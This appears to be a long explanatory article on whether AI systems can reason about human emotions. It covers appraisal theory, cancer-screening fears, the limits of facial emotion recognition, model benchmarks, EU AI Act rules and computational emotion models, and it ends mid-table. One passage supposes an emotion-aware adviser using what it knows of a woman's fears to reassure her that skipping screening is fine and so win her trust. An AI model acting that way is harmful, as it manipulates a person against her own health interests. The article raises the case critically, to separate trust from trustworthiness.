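# Emotional cognition in AI systems: whether machines can model human fears, motivations and values

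## What emotional cognition is and why it is asked of machines

Emotional cognition, which psychologists also call affective cognition, is reasoning about why a person feels something: what they believe, want, fear and value, and how they judge what has happened to them. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Amy, a high-school student who wants to attend a local state college while her parents want her to attend a private one. The private college admits her, the state college rejects her, and she is disappointed. A friend who knows which college Amy wanted can infer from her disappointment that it rejected her. Another friend who knows the results but not which college she wanted can infer her preference from the same disappointment.

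People now talk to chatbots about relationships, careers, loneliness and similar matters. Usage figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, put these conversations at roughly 3% of the total. Gandhi and colleagues point out that this could come to millions of conversations a day across general-purpose chatbots. In many of them, people ask for advice. A human adviser who didn't know what a client fears or cares about would give poor advice, and it's natural to expect the same of a machine.

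Suppose a woman has declined nine of ten invitations to cancer screening. She tells an AI adviser this and asks what she should do.

### Recognising, reasoning, responding and having

An emotion-recognition system assigns an emotion label to a signal such as a face, a voice or a sentence. It would label her message "anxious", which is probably correct but nearly useless to her, since she knows she is anxious. Gandhi and colleagues class recognition as a perception task, in which the system tries to infer a label from the stimulus alone. A single label also fails to capture mixed emotions. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of someone who ends a long relationship and feels relieved and guilty at once. The relief and the guilt come from different things the person cares about, and choosing only one label would miss that.

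Emotional cognition includes working out exactly what someone fears, for example when a woman avoids cancer screening. *Barriers to cervical cancer and breast cancer screening uptake*, a review of 67 articles from low- and middle-income countries, found fear of the result in 27 of them, fear of pain in 20, and fear of gossip, stigma or shame in 10. One article described women who were afraid of discovering that they had caught the disease from their husbands. All of these women might come across as anxious, but telling them that the test hardly hurts would help only those who fear pain. An adviser would also have to work out what each woman cares about and what would change her mind.

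Replying kindly is a separate skill from working out what someone feels, and a system can be good at the second but bad at the first. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine language models from 2025. One part of the test had questions with right answers, which required the models to name an emotion, predict what someone would feel or judge how serious a crisis was. The other part was open conversation, which they scored by comparing the models' replies in pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 came second on the questions in both Chinese and English, but last in Chinese conversation and eighth in English. Kimi-k2, a Chinese model, came first in English conversation but sixth on the English questions. The gap between the two skills still matters, although the ranks no longer matter much because newer models have replaced all nine.

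In one of their scenarios, a wife cooks an anniversary dinner and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then gave a structured list of options. Doubao-seed-1.6, a Chinese model, recognized that she was hurt because he had remembered the other woman's birthday. That reply was kinder largely because it identified why she was upset, so the two abilities overlap even though a model's scores on them can differ.

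Having an emotion is a separate question, and researchers who measure empathy in chatbots often set it aside. *SENSE-7* (2025), a scheme for recording how empathetic users find an AI system, counts only what the user perceives and treats any inner resonance in the system as irrelevant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against taking a reply that sounds empathetic as evidence of a felt state. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) set a standard that doesn't depend on conscious feeling. When a person becomes afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act. On their account, a system has emotions only if something comparable reorganises its processing, so representing the concept of fear is not enough. By that standard, an adviser could reason about the woman's fear without having any, though how far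 such reasoning can go is disputed.

### How appraisal turns one event into many emotions

Reasoning about emotions requires a theory of what causes them, and the leading candidate in psychology is appraisal theory. An appraisal is a person's judgement of an event, such as whether it serves their goals, who caused it and whether they can control it. According to the theory, this appraisal determines which emotion they feel, so people who judge the same event differently will feel differently about it.

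*The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) describes a study in which more than 3,000 working adults in several countries imagined overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them at a party. Many picked more than one emotion. Anger was the most common answer at 42.8%, followed by sadness at 38.3% and contempt at 23.8%, but 14.2% expected to feel good humour. People can react differently to the same event because they differ in whether they think the friends meant it, whether the remarks were fair, and how the friendship will be affected. The participants may have misjudged how they would react at a real party.

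Knowing the facts about an event is different from appraising it. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, Lazarus (1991) argued that knowledge stays relatively cold until a person sees that they have something to gain or lose. The woman may know the survival statistics and feel nothing about them until a letter arrives with her name on it. Lazarus held that appraisal is both necessary and sufficient for emotion, and admitted that this was the most controversial position he could take. An adviser needs only the weaker claim that the same belief affects different people differently. Lazarus wrote that people in Japan seem to blame themselves more for failing through lack of effort than through lack of ability, while in the United States lack of ability hurts more and lack of effort often serves as an excuse.

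Theorists divide up the judgement in different ways. The psychologist Klaus Scherer's scheme, as *Conscious experience and emotion* summarises it, has four main dimensions, and each becomes a question about the invitation letter:

- Relevance: does this concern me, or people close to me?
- Implications: what will follow from it for my wellbeing and my goals?
- Coping potential: could I deal with those consequences, or adjust to them?
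- Normative significance: what does it mean for how I see myself, and for what others expect of me?

*Predictors of pre- and post-competition affective states in male martial artists* sets out the six entries in Lazarus's list: relevance to a goal, whether the event helps or harms that goal, the type of personal goal at stake, blame or credit, coping potential, and expectations about the future. Scherer and Moors organise the experimental evidence under five headings: novelty, pleasantness, agency, control or power, and fairness. The lists overlap heavily, but none is final, and Gandhi and colleagues cite one count of 47 dimensions.

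Different emotions go with different patterns of judgement. *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds* (Scherer and Meuleman, 2013) lists the predicted patterns for several emotions, including three that all begin with something bad for the person's goals. "Open" means the theory allows any answer.

| Judgement | Fear | Sadness | Rage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused it | Someone else | Open | Someone else |
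| How likely the outcome is | High | Very high | Very high |
| How urgent it is | Very high | Low | High |
| Power to affect it | Very low | Very low | High |
| Ability to adjust to it | Low | Medium | High |

Researchers tested such predictions by collecting recalled emotional events from 5,969 people, who each chose one or two of 13 emotion words and answered questions about how they had judged the event. A program given only the judgements picked one of the chosen words on its first guess in 51% of cases, far above chance. People recalled the emotion and the judgement together, though, so the result can't show that one caused the other. Gandhi and colleagues found a clearer limit using short stories they wrote to vary how safe and how expected an outcome was. The emotion assigned by theory matched the majority's answer only 41% of the time, while individual participants agreed with the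 majority 69% of the time, so people evidently use something that the short lists of judgements leave out.

Still, the coping row of the table looks right for screening. *Utilising the COM-B model to interpret barriers and facilitators*, a study of young women and cervical screening, found similar embarrassment, fear and nervousness in those who attended and those who did not. The two groups differed clearly in how confident they were that they could cope with the test. If that holds for the woman with nine refusals, an adviser would help her more by building her confidence that she can get through the test than by telling her not to be afraid.

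### Motivation, preference and value

What a person fears depends on what matters to them, and "what they want" can mean a motivation, a preference or a value. A motivation is whatever moves a person to act, including fears and habits they may not endorse. A preference ranks one option above another, and people show their preferences in what they choose or say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". A value is something a person considers worth caring about and would give as a reason for a choice.

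In the screening case, these can differ. The woman puts the letter in a drawer because she is afraid. She has refused nine times in ten, which suggests that she prefers staying at home to going. On a calm day, she might sincerely say that catching a cancer early is well worth an unpleasant morning.

Fear can win against a value like that because an emotion can prompt action as well as register a judgement. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, a philosophical thesis on emotion-recognition technology, describes emotions as like beliefs in that they respond to evidence, and like desires in that they move people to act. One non-attender in *Utilising the COM-B model to interpret barriers and facilitators* said, "I know it's necessary but at the same time I'm scared." In *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Regarding Breast Cancer Screening Among Females*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, 93.2% agreed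 that all women should have regular breast screening and 83.6% reported fear of a diagnosis as a barrier, so most of the women must have both supported screening and feared a diagnosis.

Fear can also affect behavior in opposite directions. *Cancer Worry Distribution and Willingness to Undergo Colonoscopy* describes one explanation for the mixed findings on worry and screening, which is that fear of the examination itself may keep people away while general worry about cancer brings them in. People also don't always report the fear that influences them. In *Cancer worry frequency vs. intensity and self-reported colorectal cancer screening uptake*, Vrinten, Stoffel and colleagues (2019) cite research in which women who were not planning to have a mammogram tended to call themselves "not at all" worried about breast cancer, but also to agree that they were so fearful of cancer that they didn't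 want to know whether they had it. Vrinten and colleagues suggest that people who feel very anxious when they think about cancer may avoid thinking about it, in which case asking how often they worry will not detect their anxiety.

*What is the role of attitudinal barriers on cervical cancer screening non-attendance?* found a similar contrast among migrant women in Portugal. Women who agreed with "I don't want to know if I have cancer" had about three times the odds of not attending screening. Being scared of what the test might find made no clear difference. Only 25 women agreed with the first statement, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that two statements a recognition system would label "fear" can have quite different consequences.

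### The claim, and the case for doing without

Technology companies are among those who argue that an AI system needs emotional understanding to be a trusted partner in people's decisions. In *How do we build trust between humans and AI?*, El Kaliouby, writing as chief executive of the emotion-AI company Affectiva, describes how her mother can tell from a "hello" on the telephone that something is wrong. She argues that empathy helps to build trust between people, so it may also be the key to trust between people and AI. IBM's more recent *When AI starts to feel like someone* reports that Ruchir Puri, chief scientist at IBM Research, expects the next phase of AI to be emotional and relational. Both companies have a commercial interest in the claim. El Kaliouby's main example is a partly self-driving car, which must detect whether its driver is alert or drowsy before it hands back control.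 This does not fully support her argument, because the car could do that by recognition alone, without empathy.

The claim combines three questions, which are whether emotional understanding makes the advice better, whether it makes people trust the adviser, and whether it makes the adviser worthy of trust. The answers could easily differ. A system that had worked out what the woman fears could use this to find her a test she can face. It could also use it to tell her that skipping another test is fine, and she might trust it more as a result. Theories of trust differ on whether an adviser must also have goodwill to deserve trust, but under any of them, her trust is poor evidence that she has a good adviser.

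In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe experiments in which people rated empathetic replies from AI above those from humans and said the AI replies made them feel more heard. Yet people still tended to choose a human when they could decide who would give them empathy.

The opposite view is that a good adviser needs only the facts and the person's stated wishes. Such an adviser would tell the woman what the test can detect, how often its results are misleading and what it involves, ask what she wants, and say which option serves that best. Taking people at their word avoids basing advice on a guess about their inner life that could be wrong. Distrust of emotion in reasoning is also very old. Prégent traces Plato's and Kant's wariness of emotion to the belief that people have limited control over it. She adds that neither managed to keep emotion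 out entirely, and that Kant needed at least a feeling of respect for the moral law.

Some of the screening evidence favours the plain adviser too. *What factors influence the uptake of bowel, breast and cervical cancer screening?*, an overview of research in high-income countries, found that the most reported barrier to bowel screening was not knowing enough about the programme, and the most reported barrier to breast screening was scheduling. Leaflets and evening appointments would address much of this. The overview also found that fear of a possible diagnosis was the most widespread barrier across the three programmes combined. But when Vrinten and colleagues added the intensity of people's cancer worry to a statistical model of who had taken a bowel test in England, the share of variation explained by the model rose only from 5.8% to 6.8%.

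The plain adviser would be enough for many people who miss a test. It has difficulty when a person's stated wishes conflict, as when someone thinks the test is necessary but is too scared to go, or when those wishes leave out the reason they stay away. A defender can answer that the adviser should ask her what puts her off. That is a good answer, although knowing to ask already takes a little emotional cognition. It is harder to say what the adviser should do if she has declined nine invitations and replies that nothing in particular puts her off.

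## Reading emotion from faces, voices and words

If the woman replies that nothing in particular puts her off, an adviser might look for the answer in how she says it. Her voice may shake, or her face may tighten when the clinic comes up. Researchers were trying to read such signs by computer long before today's chatbots. The field takes its name from *Affective Computing*, a 1997 book in which the computer scientist Rosalind Picard argued that computers must be able to recognise emotion to deal naturally with people. Picard later co-founded Affectiva with El Kaliouby.

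Engineers took their list of emotions largely from the psychologist Paul Ekman. The simplest version of his theory is that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise are basic emotions, each with a typical face that people everywhere make and recognise. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the research on faces, describes an early study in which Ekman's team read short stories to Fore people in Papua New Guinea and asked them to show the face they would make if the story were about them. American students then watched videotapes of nine of them and chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness and 51% for anger, but only 18% for fear, about the same as guessing. Computer scientists still rely heavily on basic emotions to interpret faces, according to *The Emotion Labeling Problem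 in Affective Computing Research* (Montag, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

### From signal to label

A recognition system takes a signal, such as a video frame, a recording or a sentence, and turns it into features, which are measurements that should help tell one emotion from another. For a voice, these might be loudness, pitch and speed. For a face, many researchers use the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions into numbered movements, such as unit 4, a lowered brow, and unit 12, a pull at the corners of the lips. Newer systems learn their own features from the raw signal.

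The developers also need training data, meaning thousands of examples that already have an emotion label. A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, and training adjusts those numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Given a new face, it computes a score *z* for each label and usually converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

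The output is the label with the highest confidence. Microsoft's Emotion API, which Barrett and colleagues discuss, gave confidences for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. A confidence of 0.9 for fear means the face closely resembles training faces labeled "fear". It would mean a 90% chance that the woman is afraid only if those labels were right, the people in the training data were like her, and the developers had checked the confidences against real outcomes.

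So it matters who supplied the labels. In many datasets they come from actors who posed the emotion on request, or from annotators who labelled the emotion they saw in a face. Montag and colleagues give the example of someone in deep mourning who hides it behind a happy expression. If annotators label that face "happiness", the classifier learns to do the same, and a test that uses the same annotators will count its answer as correct. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise readers of this research to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement".

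Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, separate three questions that researchers have often run together: what faces people make when they feel something, how well observers can tell what they feel, and how observers respond to a face regardless of what the person feels. Posed faces can help answer the third question, but they're poor evidence about the first two.

Someone also has to choose the list of labels, and a face can't be labelled "determined" if that word isn't on it. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* compares two research programmes whose methods led to very different numbers of emotional dimensions. In one, people watched short videos and chose among 34 emotion words.

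One remedy is to label only the movement, for example "wide-eyed" instead of "afraid". This is more honest, but Montag and colleagues point out that a system trained only on such labels learns about behaviour and never about emotion. They suggest having the people in the recordings label their own emotions. That should usually work better, but it depends on how well people know their own feelings. The women who said they were "not at all" worried about breast cancer, but were too fearful to want to know whether they had it, would have given misleading labels.

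Barrett and colleagues found no physical measure that reliably distinguishes one emotion from the others. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Every emotion label therefore depends at some point on somebody's judgement.

### What a scowl is evidence of

A system that detects a scowl and reports anger can make two kinds of error. The first is misreading the facial movement, which is an engineering problem. In 2017, programs that coded facial movements agreed with experts more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit, front-facing images, but less than 83% of the time on images from less controlled conditions. The programs have very likely improved since then. The second error is wrongly inferring anger from the scowl. If people often scowl for other reasons, better cameras and algorithms won't fix this error.

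Psychologists call this step a reverse inference. Studies typically measure how often angry people scowl, whereas the system needs to know how often scowling people are angry. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / p(scowl)

Suppose office workers are angry 5% of the time. They scowl for 30% of that time, and for 5% of the rest because they are concentrating. Angry scowls then take up 1.5% of the working day and other scowls 4.75%, so a scowl means anger only 24% of the time. Nobody knows the real figure, because most published studies don't report how often people scowl when they are not angry.

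Estimates of how often angry people scowl vary with what counts as a scowl. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett puts it at about 25%. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, including those who make only some of the movements. The 2019 review cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett and colleagues conclude that these faces occur more often than chance, but not reliably or specifically enough to infer what a person feels.

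Durán and Fernández-Dols, the psychologists who did that meta-analysis, published a fuller account in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). The average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted face was .13 when they counted only complete expressions, and .23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was .30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces.

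Basic-emotion researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, reply that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. They add that it would have been larger if the meta-analysis had not excluded some studies from its main analyses, including those that followed the same person through several emotions. Keltner, Tracy and colleagues (2019), in *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says*, reject other critics' claim that the theory has failed. Its defenders expect faces to vary around a typical pattern, partly because people hide or exaggerate their feelings to suit the company they are in, so they don't claim that every angry person scowls.

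A correlation of .30 is too small for reading an individual, though Witkower and colleagues may well be right that it is large by the standards of psychology. It means that the strength of the feeling accounts for about 9% of the variation in the strength of the expression. More recent evidence for the link has the same limit. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos. Their facial movements predicted very well how viewers felt about a given video on average, but individuals varied a lot, and an AI adviser reading one person can't average over many.

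Much of the variation comes from context. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match. Only eight of them gave the smile that supposedly marks true happiness, with raised cheeks and wrinkles at the corners of the eyes, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Whether the fighters were facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were.

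Context affects the observer too. People told a story about someone who is determined or puzzled will match a scowling face to it as readily as others match the face to anger. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face, which is supposed to show fear, as a threat to attack. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, raters judged photographs of actors with and without the scenario each actor was portraying, and their judgements of the emotion changed with the scenario. Adults don't always use context, though. When shown pictures of a scowling face on a body that held a soiled nappy, children looked back and forth between face and body, while adults relied on the face alone.

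### Naming the emotion without explaining it

Current multimodal models can take in some of this context, since they process the scene and the words as well as the face. *From Surface to Depth* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether they can also say why a person feels something. The researchers gave 19 existing models 1,008 video clips, using whichever of picture, sound and transcript each model could handle. They asked the general-purpose models to explain why the person might feel as they do, then choose one of eight labels.

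To score the explanations, the team had a small language model extract what each answer said about six matters, drawn mostly from appraisal theory: whether the situation suits the person's goals, whether they can cope, who is responsible, what they expect next, how worked up they are, and what they feel inclined to do. Another model then measured how close in meaning each extract was to a reference text. Any matter an answer left out scored zero. The appraisal score is the average of the six scores, times 100. The team trained the last model in these results, CogEmo-MoE, for this task.

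| Model | Correct labels | Appraisal score |
|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-Flash | 55.4% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 51.6% | 48.3 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 59.1% | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.1% | 46.1 |
| CogEmo-MoE | 71.4% | 70.6 |

VideoChat-Flash, a small open model, scored nine points higher than GPT-5.2 at labelling emotions, but almost nothing in its explanations matched the reference ones. Li and colleagues conclude that recognising an emotion does not imply understanding it.

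The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers are weaker evidence for it than they seem. "Neutral" was the right label for 43.8% of the clips, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have come within three points of GPT-5.2. On a measure that gives all eight labels equal weight, VideoChat-Flash's lead shrinks to about two points (39.1 against 36.9). Its appraisal score is also hard to interpret because the prompt never mentioned the six matters. A model that answered briefly would score close to zero even if it could have said more.

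Another weakness is that GPT-5.4 drafted the reference texts, although people then checked and corrected them against the clips. CogEmo-MoE trained on nearly 40,000 explanations produced the same way, so it could have learned their style. When the researchers withheld either the picture or the sound, its share of correct labels fell from 71.4% to about 63%, but its appraisal score fell by less than one point. Either the transcripts contained nearly everything needed for the explanations, or the score partly rewards answers that sound like the references.

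A model's rank at labelling emotions is a poor guide to its rank at explaining them. Of the 19 models that Li and colleagues did not train themselves, GPT-5.2 had the best appraisal score, but six others labelled more clips correctly. A system's advertised accuracy at naming emotions is therefore weak evidence that it can work out their causes.

### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reflects the scientific doubts. Its preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings of emotion recognition, the same three that Barrett and colleagues found in the research on faces.

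Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this exception is narrow and doesn't allow employers to monitor staff for stress or burnout.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions, so a car may monitor a professional driver for drowsiness. Typed words are not biometric data, so a chatbot that infers fear from a written message falls outside the definition. The guidelines also limit the ban to systems that use biometric data.

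Elsewhere emotion recognition is generally legal, but since 2 August 2026 organisations that use it have had to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for lawful uses in detecting and investigating crime. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which will require providers to manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. These requirements were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and other uses on the Act's high-risk list. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates. The amendment did not postpone the ban or the duty to inform.

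If the woman with nine refusals rings an adviser that analyses her voice for emotion, the company behind it must therefore tell her, but these rules don't require it to if she types the same words.

### A correct label in the screening case

Suppose she calls one calm evening, weeks after putting the letter in the drawer, and talks about screening without fear. The system correctly labels her emotion "neutral". But when the next letter arrives, she may be frightened again and refuse a tenth time. Her decision depends on how she feels then, and the label describes only how she felt during the call.

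Suppose instead that her voice shakes and the system correctly reports fear. The label doesn't distinguish fear of pain from fear of the result or of gossip, so the adviser still can't tell whether she would welcome a gentler test. To predict that, it would need to know what she believes will happen at the clinic and what she most wants to avoid.

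## Computing what someone will feel from what they believe and want

Since the late 1980s, researchers have written programs that calculate what a person will feel from what that person believes and wants. Many of them use the OCC model, which Ortony, Clore and Collins introduced in their 1988 book *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*. *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) describes a program that recalculates a character's emotions whenever its beliefs or plans change. *Affective cognition* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2015) presents a statistical model of how ordinary people work out what someone else feels. A later model infers the motives of a player on the British game show *Golden Balls* from a single choice, then predicts 20 emotions.

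### Rules for artificial characters

The OCC model sorts emotions by whether they are about an event, an action or an object. An event can help or harm a person's goals, an action can deserve praise or blame, and an object can be attractive or unattractive. Shame, for example, is disapproval of one's own blameworthy action. Ortony and colleagues reject telling emotions apart by facial expressions and bodily feelings, because these depend too much on how strong the emotion is and are poor evidence of which one it is. Defining each emotion by a judgement avoids that problem and gives programmers rules they can write down. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) names five systems that use the model's variables, including GAMYGDALA, which generates emotions for interactive characters.

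*The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) counts 22 categories of emotion in OCC and warns that many developers expect the model to be all they will need. They discover what it leaves out, including the context in which emotions arise, only while building a character, and may end up with "an unconvincing clown". OCC's rules also start from a judgement, such as "undesirable", that someone has to supply for every event in the story. In *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023), a language model made these judgements itself. Given twelve situations and a set of OCC-style rules, it chose the right emotion for ten. It missed disappointment and the despair of having a fear confirmed, both of which depend on what the person expected beforehand.

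EMA works out more of these judgements itself. The program holds a list of statements about the world, such as "the bird is approaching", and records how likely each one is and how good or bad it would be for the character. It also represents what the character could do and what each action would change. From this it calculates how desirable, likely and unexpected something is, who is responsible for it and whether the character has any control over it. Simple rules then assign the emotion. Something bad produces fear if it may happen and sadness if it is certain. Something good produces hope if it may happen and joy if it is certain. If somebody else caused the bad thing and the character has some control over it, the result is anger.

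The bird comes from a real incident, in which a pigeon flew in through the window while Marsella and Gratch were filming two actors. Within 2.6 seconds, one of the actors looked surprised and then afraid, raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird, relaxed, and began to worry about the bird instead. In EMA, the emotion changes because the character's beliefs change, for example when she realises that the bird is no danger to her. Appraisal is always fast and its rules stay the same, whereas some psychologists explain such sequences by separate fast and slow kinds of appraisal. Marsella and Gratch guessed the actor's thoughts from the video, so the incident illustrates how EMA works but doesn't test whether it is right.

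EMA also models how people cope with an emotion. When a character has some control over a threat, the program favours making a plan or looking for information. When control is low, it favours avoiding the threat, ignoring information about it, underestimating the danger, or caring less about the outcome. Suppose the woman with nine refusals thinks that the test may find cancer and that nothing could be done about it. EMA would label this fear and favour ignoring the letter. If she instead believed that doctors can treat an early cancer, EMA would favour planning to go. This fits the finding that women who attended cervical screening were more confident of coping with the test. But the finding is weak support for EMA, because Marsella and Gratch took their rules largely from appraisal theory, in which coping is already central.

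### How people predict each other's emotions

A lay theory of emotion is what ordinary people know about the causes and effects of emotions, even if they can't state it. Ong and colleagues studied it with a game in which a stick figure spins a wheel and wins one of three amounts of money. One hundred people watched these spins and rated how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted, content and disappointed the figure felt.

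The researchers tried seven features of the outcome and found that three were enough to predict most of the emotions. One was the amount won. Another was the prediction error, which is the amount won minus what the wheel pays on average. Winning $60 gives a prediction error of +20 on a wheel that pays $40 on average, and −20 on one that pays $80. The third was the size of the prediction error regardless of its sign. For happiness, the equation was

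happiness = c₀ + c₁ × win + c₂ × PE + c₃ × |PE| + ε

where PE is the prediction error, the c's are numbers fitted to people's ratings, and ε is the variation left over. Including |PE| allows a shortfall to affect happiness more than a windfall of the same size, and the ratings did show this. How narrowly the wheel had missed a better prize added too little to keep in the equation.

People can also reason from an emotion back to its cause. In a second experiment, 122 people saw the figure's emotions while a grey square hid where the wheel had stopped, and judged how likely each of the three prizes was. The model made the same judgement with Bayes' rule, multiplying how well each prize would explain the emotions by that prize's share of the wheel. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.81. Judgements from two halves of the participants correlated with each other at about 0.90, so the model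 had little room to improve.

A third experiment added computer-generated faces, which the researchers paired with the prizes at random. When people saw both, a model that combined the two predicted their ratings better (a correlation of 0.81) than models that used only the face (0.73) or only the prize (0.69). The combined model gives more weight to whichever clue narrows down the emotion more, so an ambiguous face has little effect on its prediction when the prize is a clear win.

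A wheel is an easy case because the figure makes no decisions and deals with nobody else. The model doesn't have to infer what the figure cares about, and it predicts the same emotions for everyone who wins the same prize on the same wheel.

### Inferring motives from one choice

Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, chose a game that depends on what people care about. In the "Split or Steal" round of *Golden Balls*, two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they can talk in front of the audience and promise each other anything.

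A player who cared only about money would always steal, since stealing pays more if the partner splits and the same if the partner steals. Real players split about half the time, so they must care about other things as well. The model estimates these other motives by inverse planning, working backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that probably produced it.

To work backwards, the model first needs a way to work forwards, from motives to a choice. A simulated player calculates the expected utility of splitting and of stealing, in other words how good each choice is likely to turn out:

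E[U(a₁)] = Σ_{a₂} π(a₂) × [ω_M · ν(Money − m) − ω_A · ν(AI) − ω_D · ν(DI)]

- a₁ is the player's own choice and a₂ is the partner's. The sum Σ runs over the two choices the partner could make.
- π(a₂) is the probability that the player gives to the partner's choice.
- Money is what the player would win, and m is what the player expected to win before seeing the size of the pot.
- AI (advantageous inequity) is how much more the player would get than the partner, and DI (disadvantageous inequity) is how much less.
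- ω_M, ω_A and ω_D are weights between 0 and 1 for how much the player cares about money, about not taking more than a fair share, and about not ending up behind.
- ν is a function that shrinks large amounts, so that each extra dollar counts for less.

The minus signs mean inequality makes an outcome worse. Inequality has two weights because someone may hate being left with nothing while the partner takes the pot, but be happy to do the same to the partner.

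The game is public, so Houlihan and colleagues added three more weights for reputation. Before choosing to split or steal, a simulated player predicts what each choice would lead viewers to conclude about his or her motives. A choice becomes less appealing if it would look greedy and more appealing if it would look fair, and both effects are stronger when the pot is large.

A player doesn't always pick the choice with the higher expected utility. The model uses the softmax rule, the same formula that turns a classifier's scores into confidences:

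P(a₁ | ω, π) = exp(λ · E[U(a₁)]) / Σ_a exp(λ · E[U(a)])

Here ω stands for all six weights and π for the player's belief about the partner. The expected utility E[U] now includes reputation, and the sum in the denominator runs over splitting and stealing. The number λ sets how consistently the player chooses the option with the higher expected utility. At λ = 0 both options are equally likely, and at a very high λ the player nearly always picks the better one.

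Bayes' rule then reverses the direction:

P(ω, π | a₁) ∝ P(a₁ | ω, π) × P(ω, π)

The last term is the prior, or how common each combination of motives and beliefs is before anyone sees the choice. The middle term comes from the softmax rule and is the probability that a player with those motives and beliefs would make this choice. Their product, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, is the updated estimate of what the player wants and believes.

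After seeing one player's choice, people drew conclusions that largely matched the model's output. They thought a player who stole cared more than one who split about money, not ending up behind, and looking like a strong competitor, and was less concerned about taking an unfair share.

### Turning motives into emotions

Once the player learns what the partner chose, the model calculates how the player would appraise the result. It makes four kinds of comparison:

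- Achieved utility is how good the result is for this player, given what the player cares about.
- Prediction error is the difference between the achieved utility and what the player expected.
- The partner counterfactual is how much better or worse the result would have been if the partner had chosen differently.
- The player counterfactual is the same comparison for the player's own choice.

The model weights each counterfactual by how likely the other choice was. It makes these comparisons for money, inequality and reputation, producing 19 numbers. Earlier research had linked disappointment and relief to events outside a person's control, and regret, guilt and embarrassment to what the person could have done differently.

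The last module turns the 19 numbers into predictions for 20 emotions, including devastation, contempt, guilt, relief and joy. Researchers wrote this step as rules in OCC and EMA, but Houlihan and colleagues fitted it to people's ratings. Their method pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, so that each prediction uses as few of the numbers as possible. In the fitted model, envy rises when a player who minds being behind ends up further behind than expected, and when the partner could have prevented it. Gratitude rises when the partner could have taken the money but didn't, and falls if the player wants to look like a fierce competitor.

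A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how the steps fit together. Suppose half of all players care about fairness. Those who do split with probability 0.8, and the rest split with probability 0.3. After seeing a player split, the probability that this player cares about fairness is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Suppose the pot is 100 and the player thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the partner will split. The player expects to win 0.7 × 50 = 35 from splitting. The partner steals, so the player gets 0, and the prediction error is −35. The player would have won 50 if the partner had split, but would still have won 0 by stealing, so the model predicts disappointment but no regret about money.

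The same arithmetic works for all four results. The table uses 0.7 throughout and counts only money. Its last column lists emotions that observers in the real study predicted more strongly for this player than for one who made the opposite choice when the partner's choice was the same.

| Player | Partner | Expected | Won | If the player had switched | If the partner had switched | Stronger emotion |
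|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Split | 35 | 50 | 100 | 0 | Relief, gratitude |
| Split | Steal | 35 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Envy |
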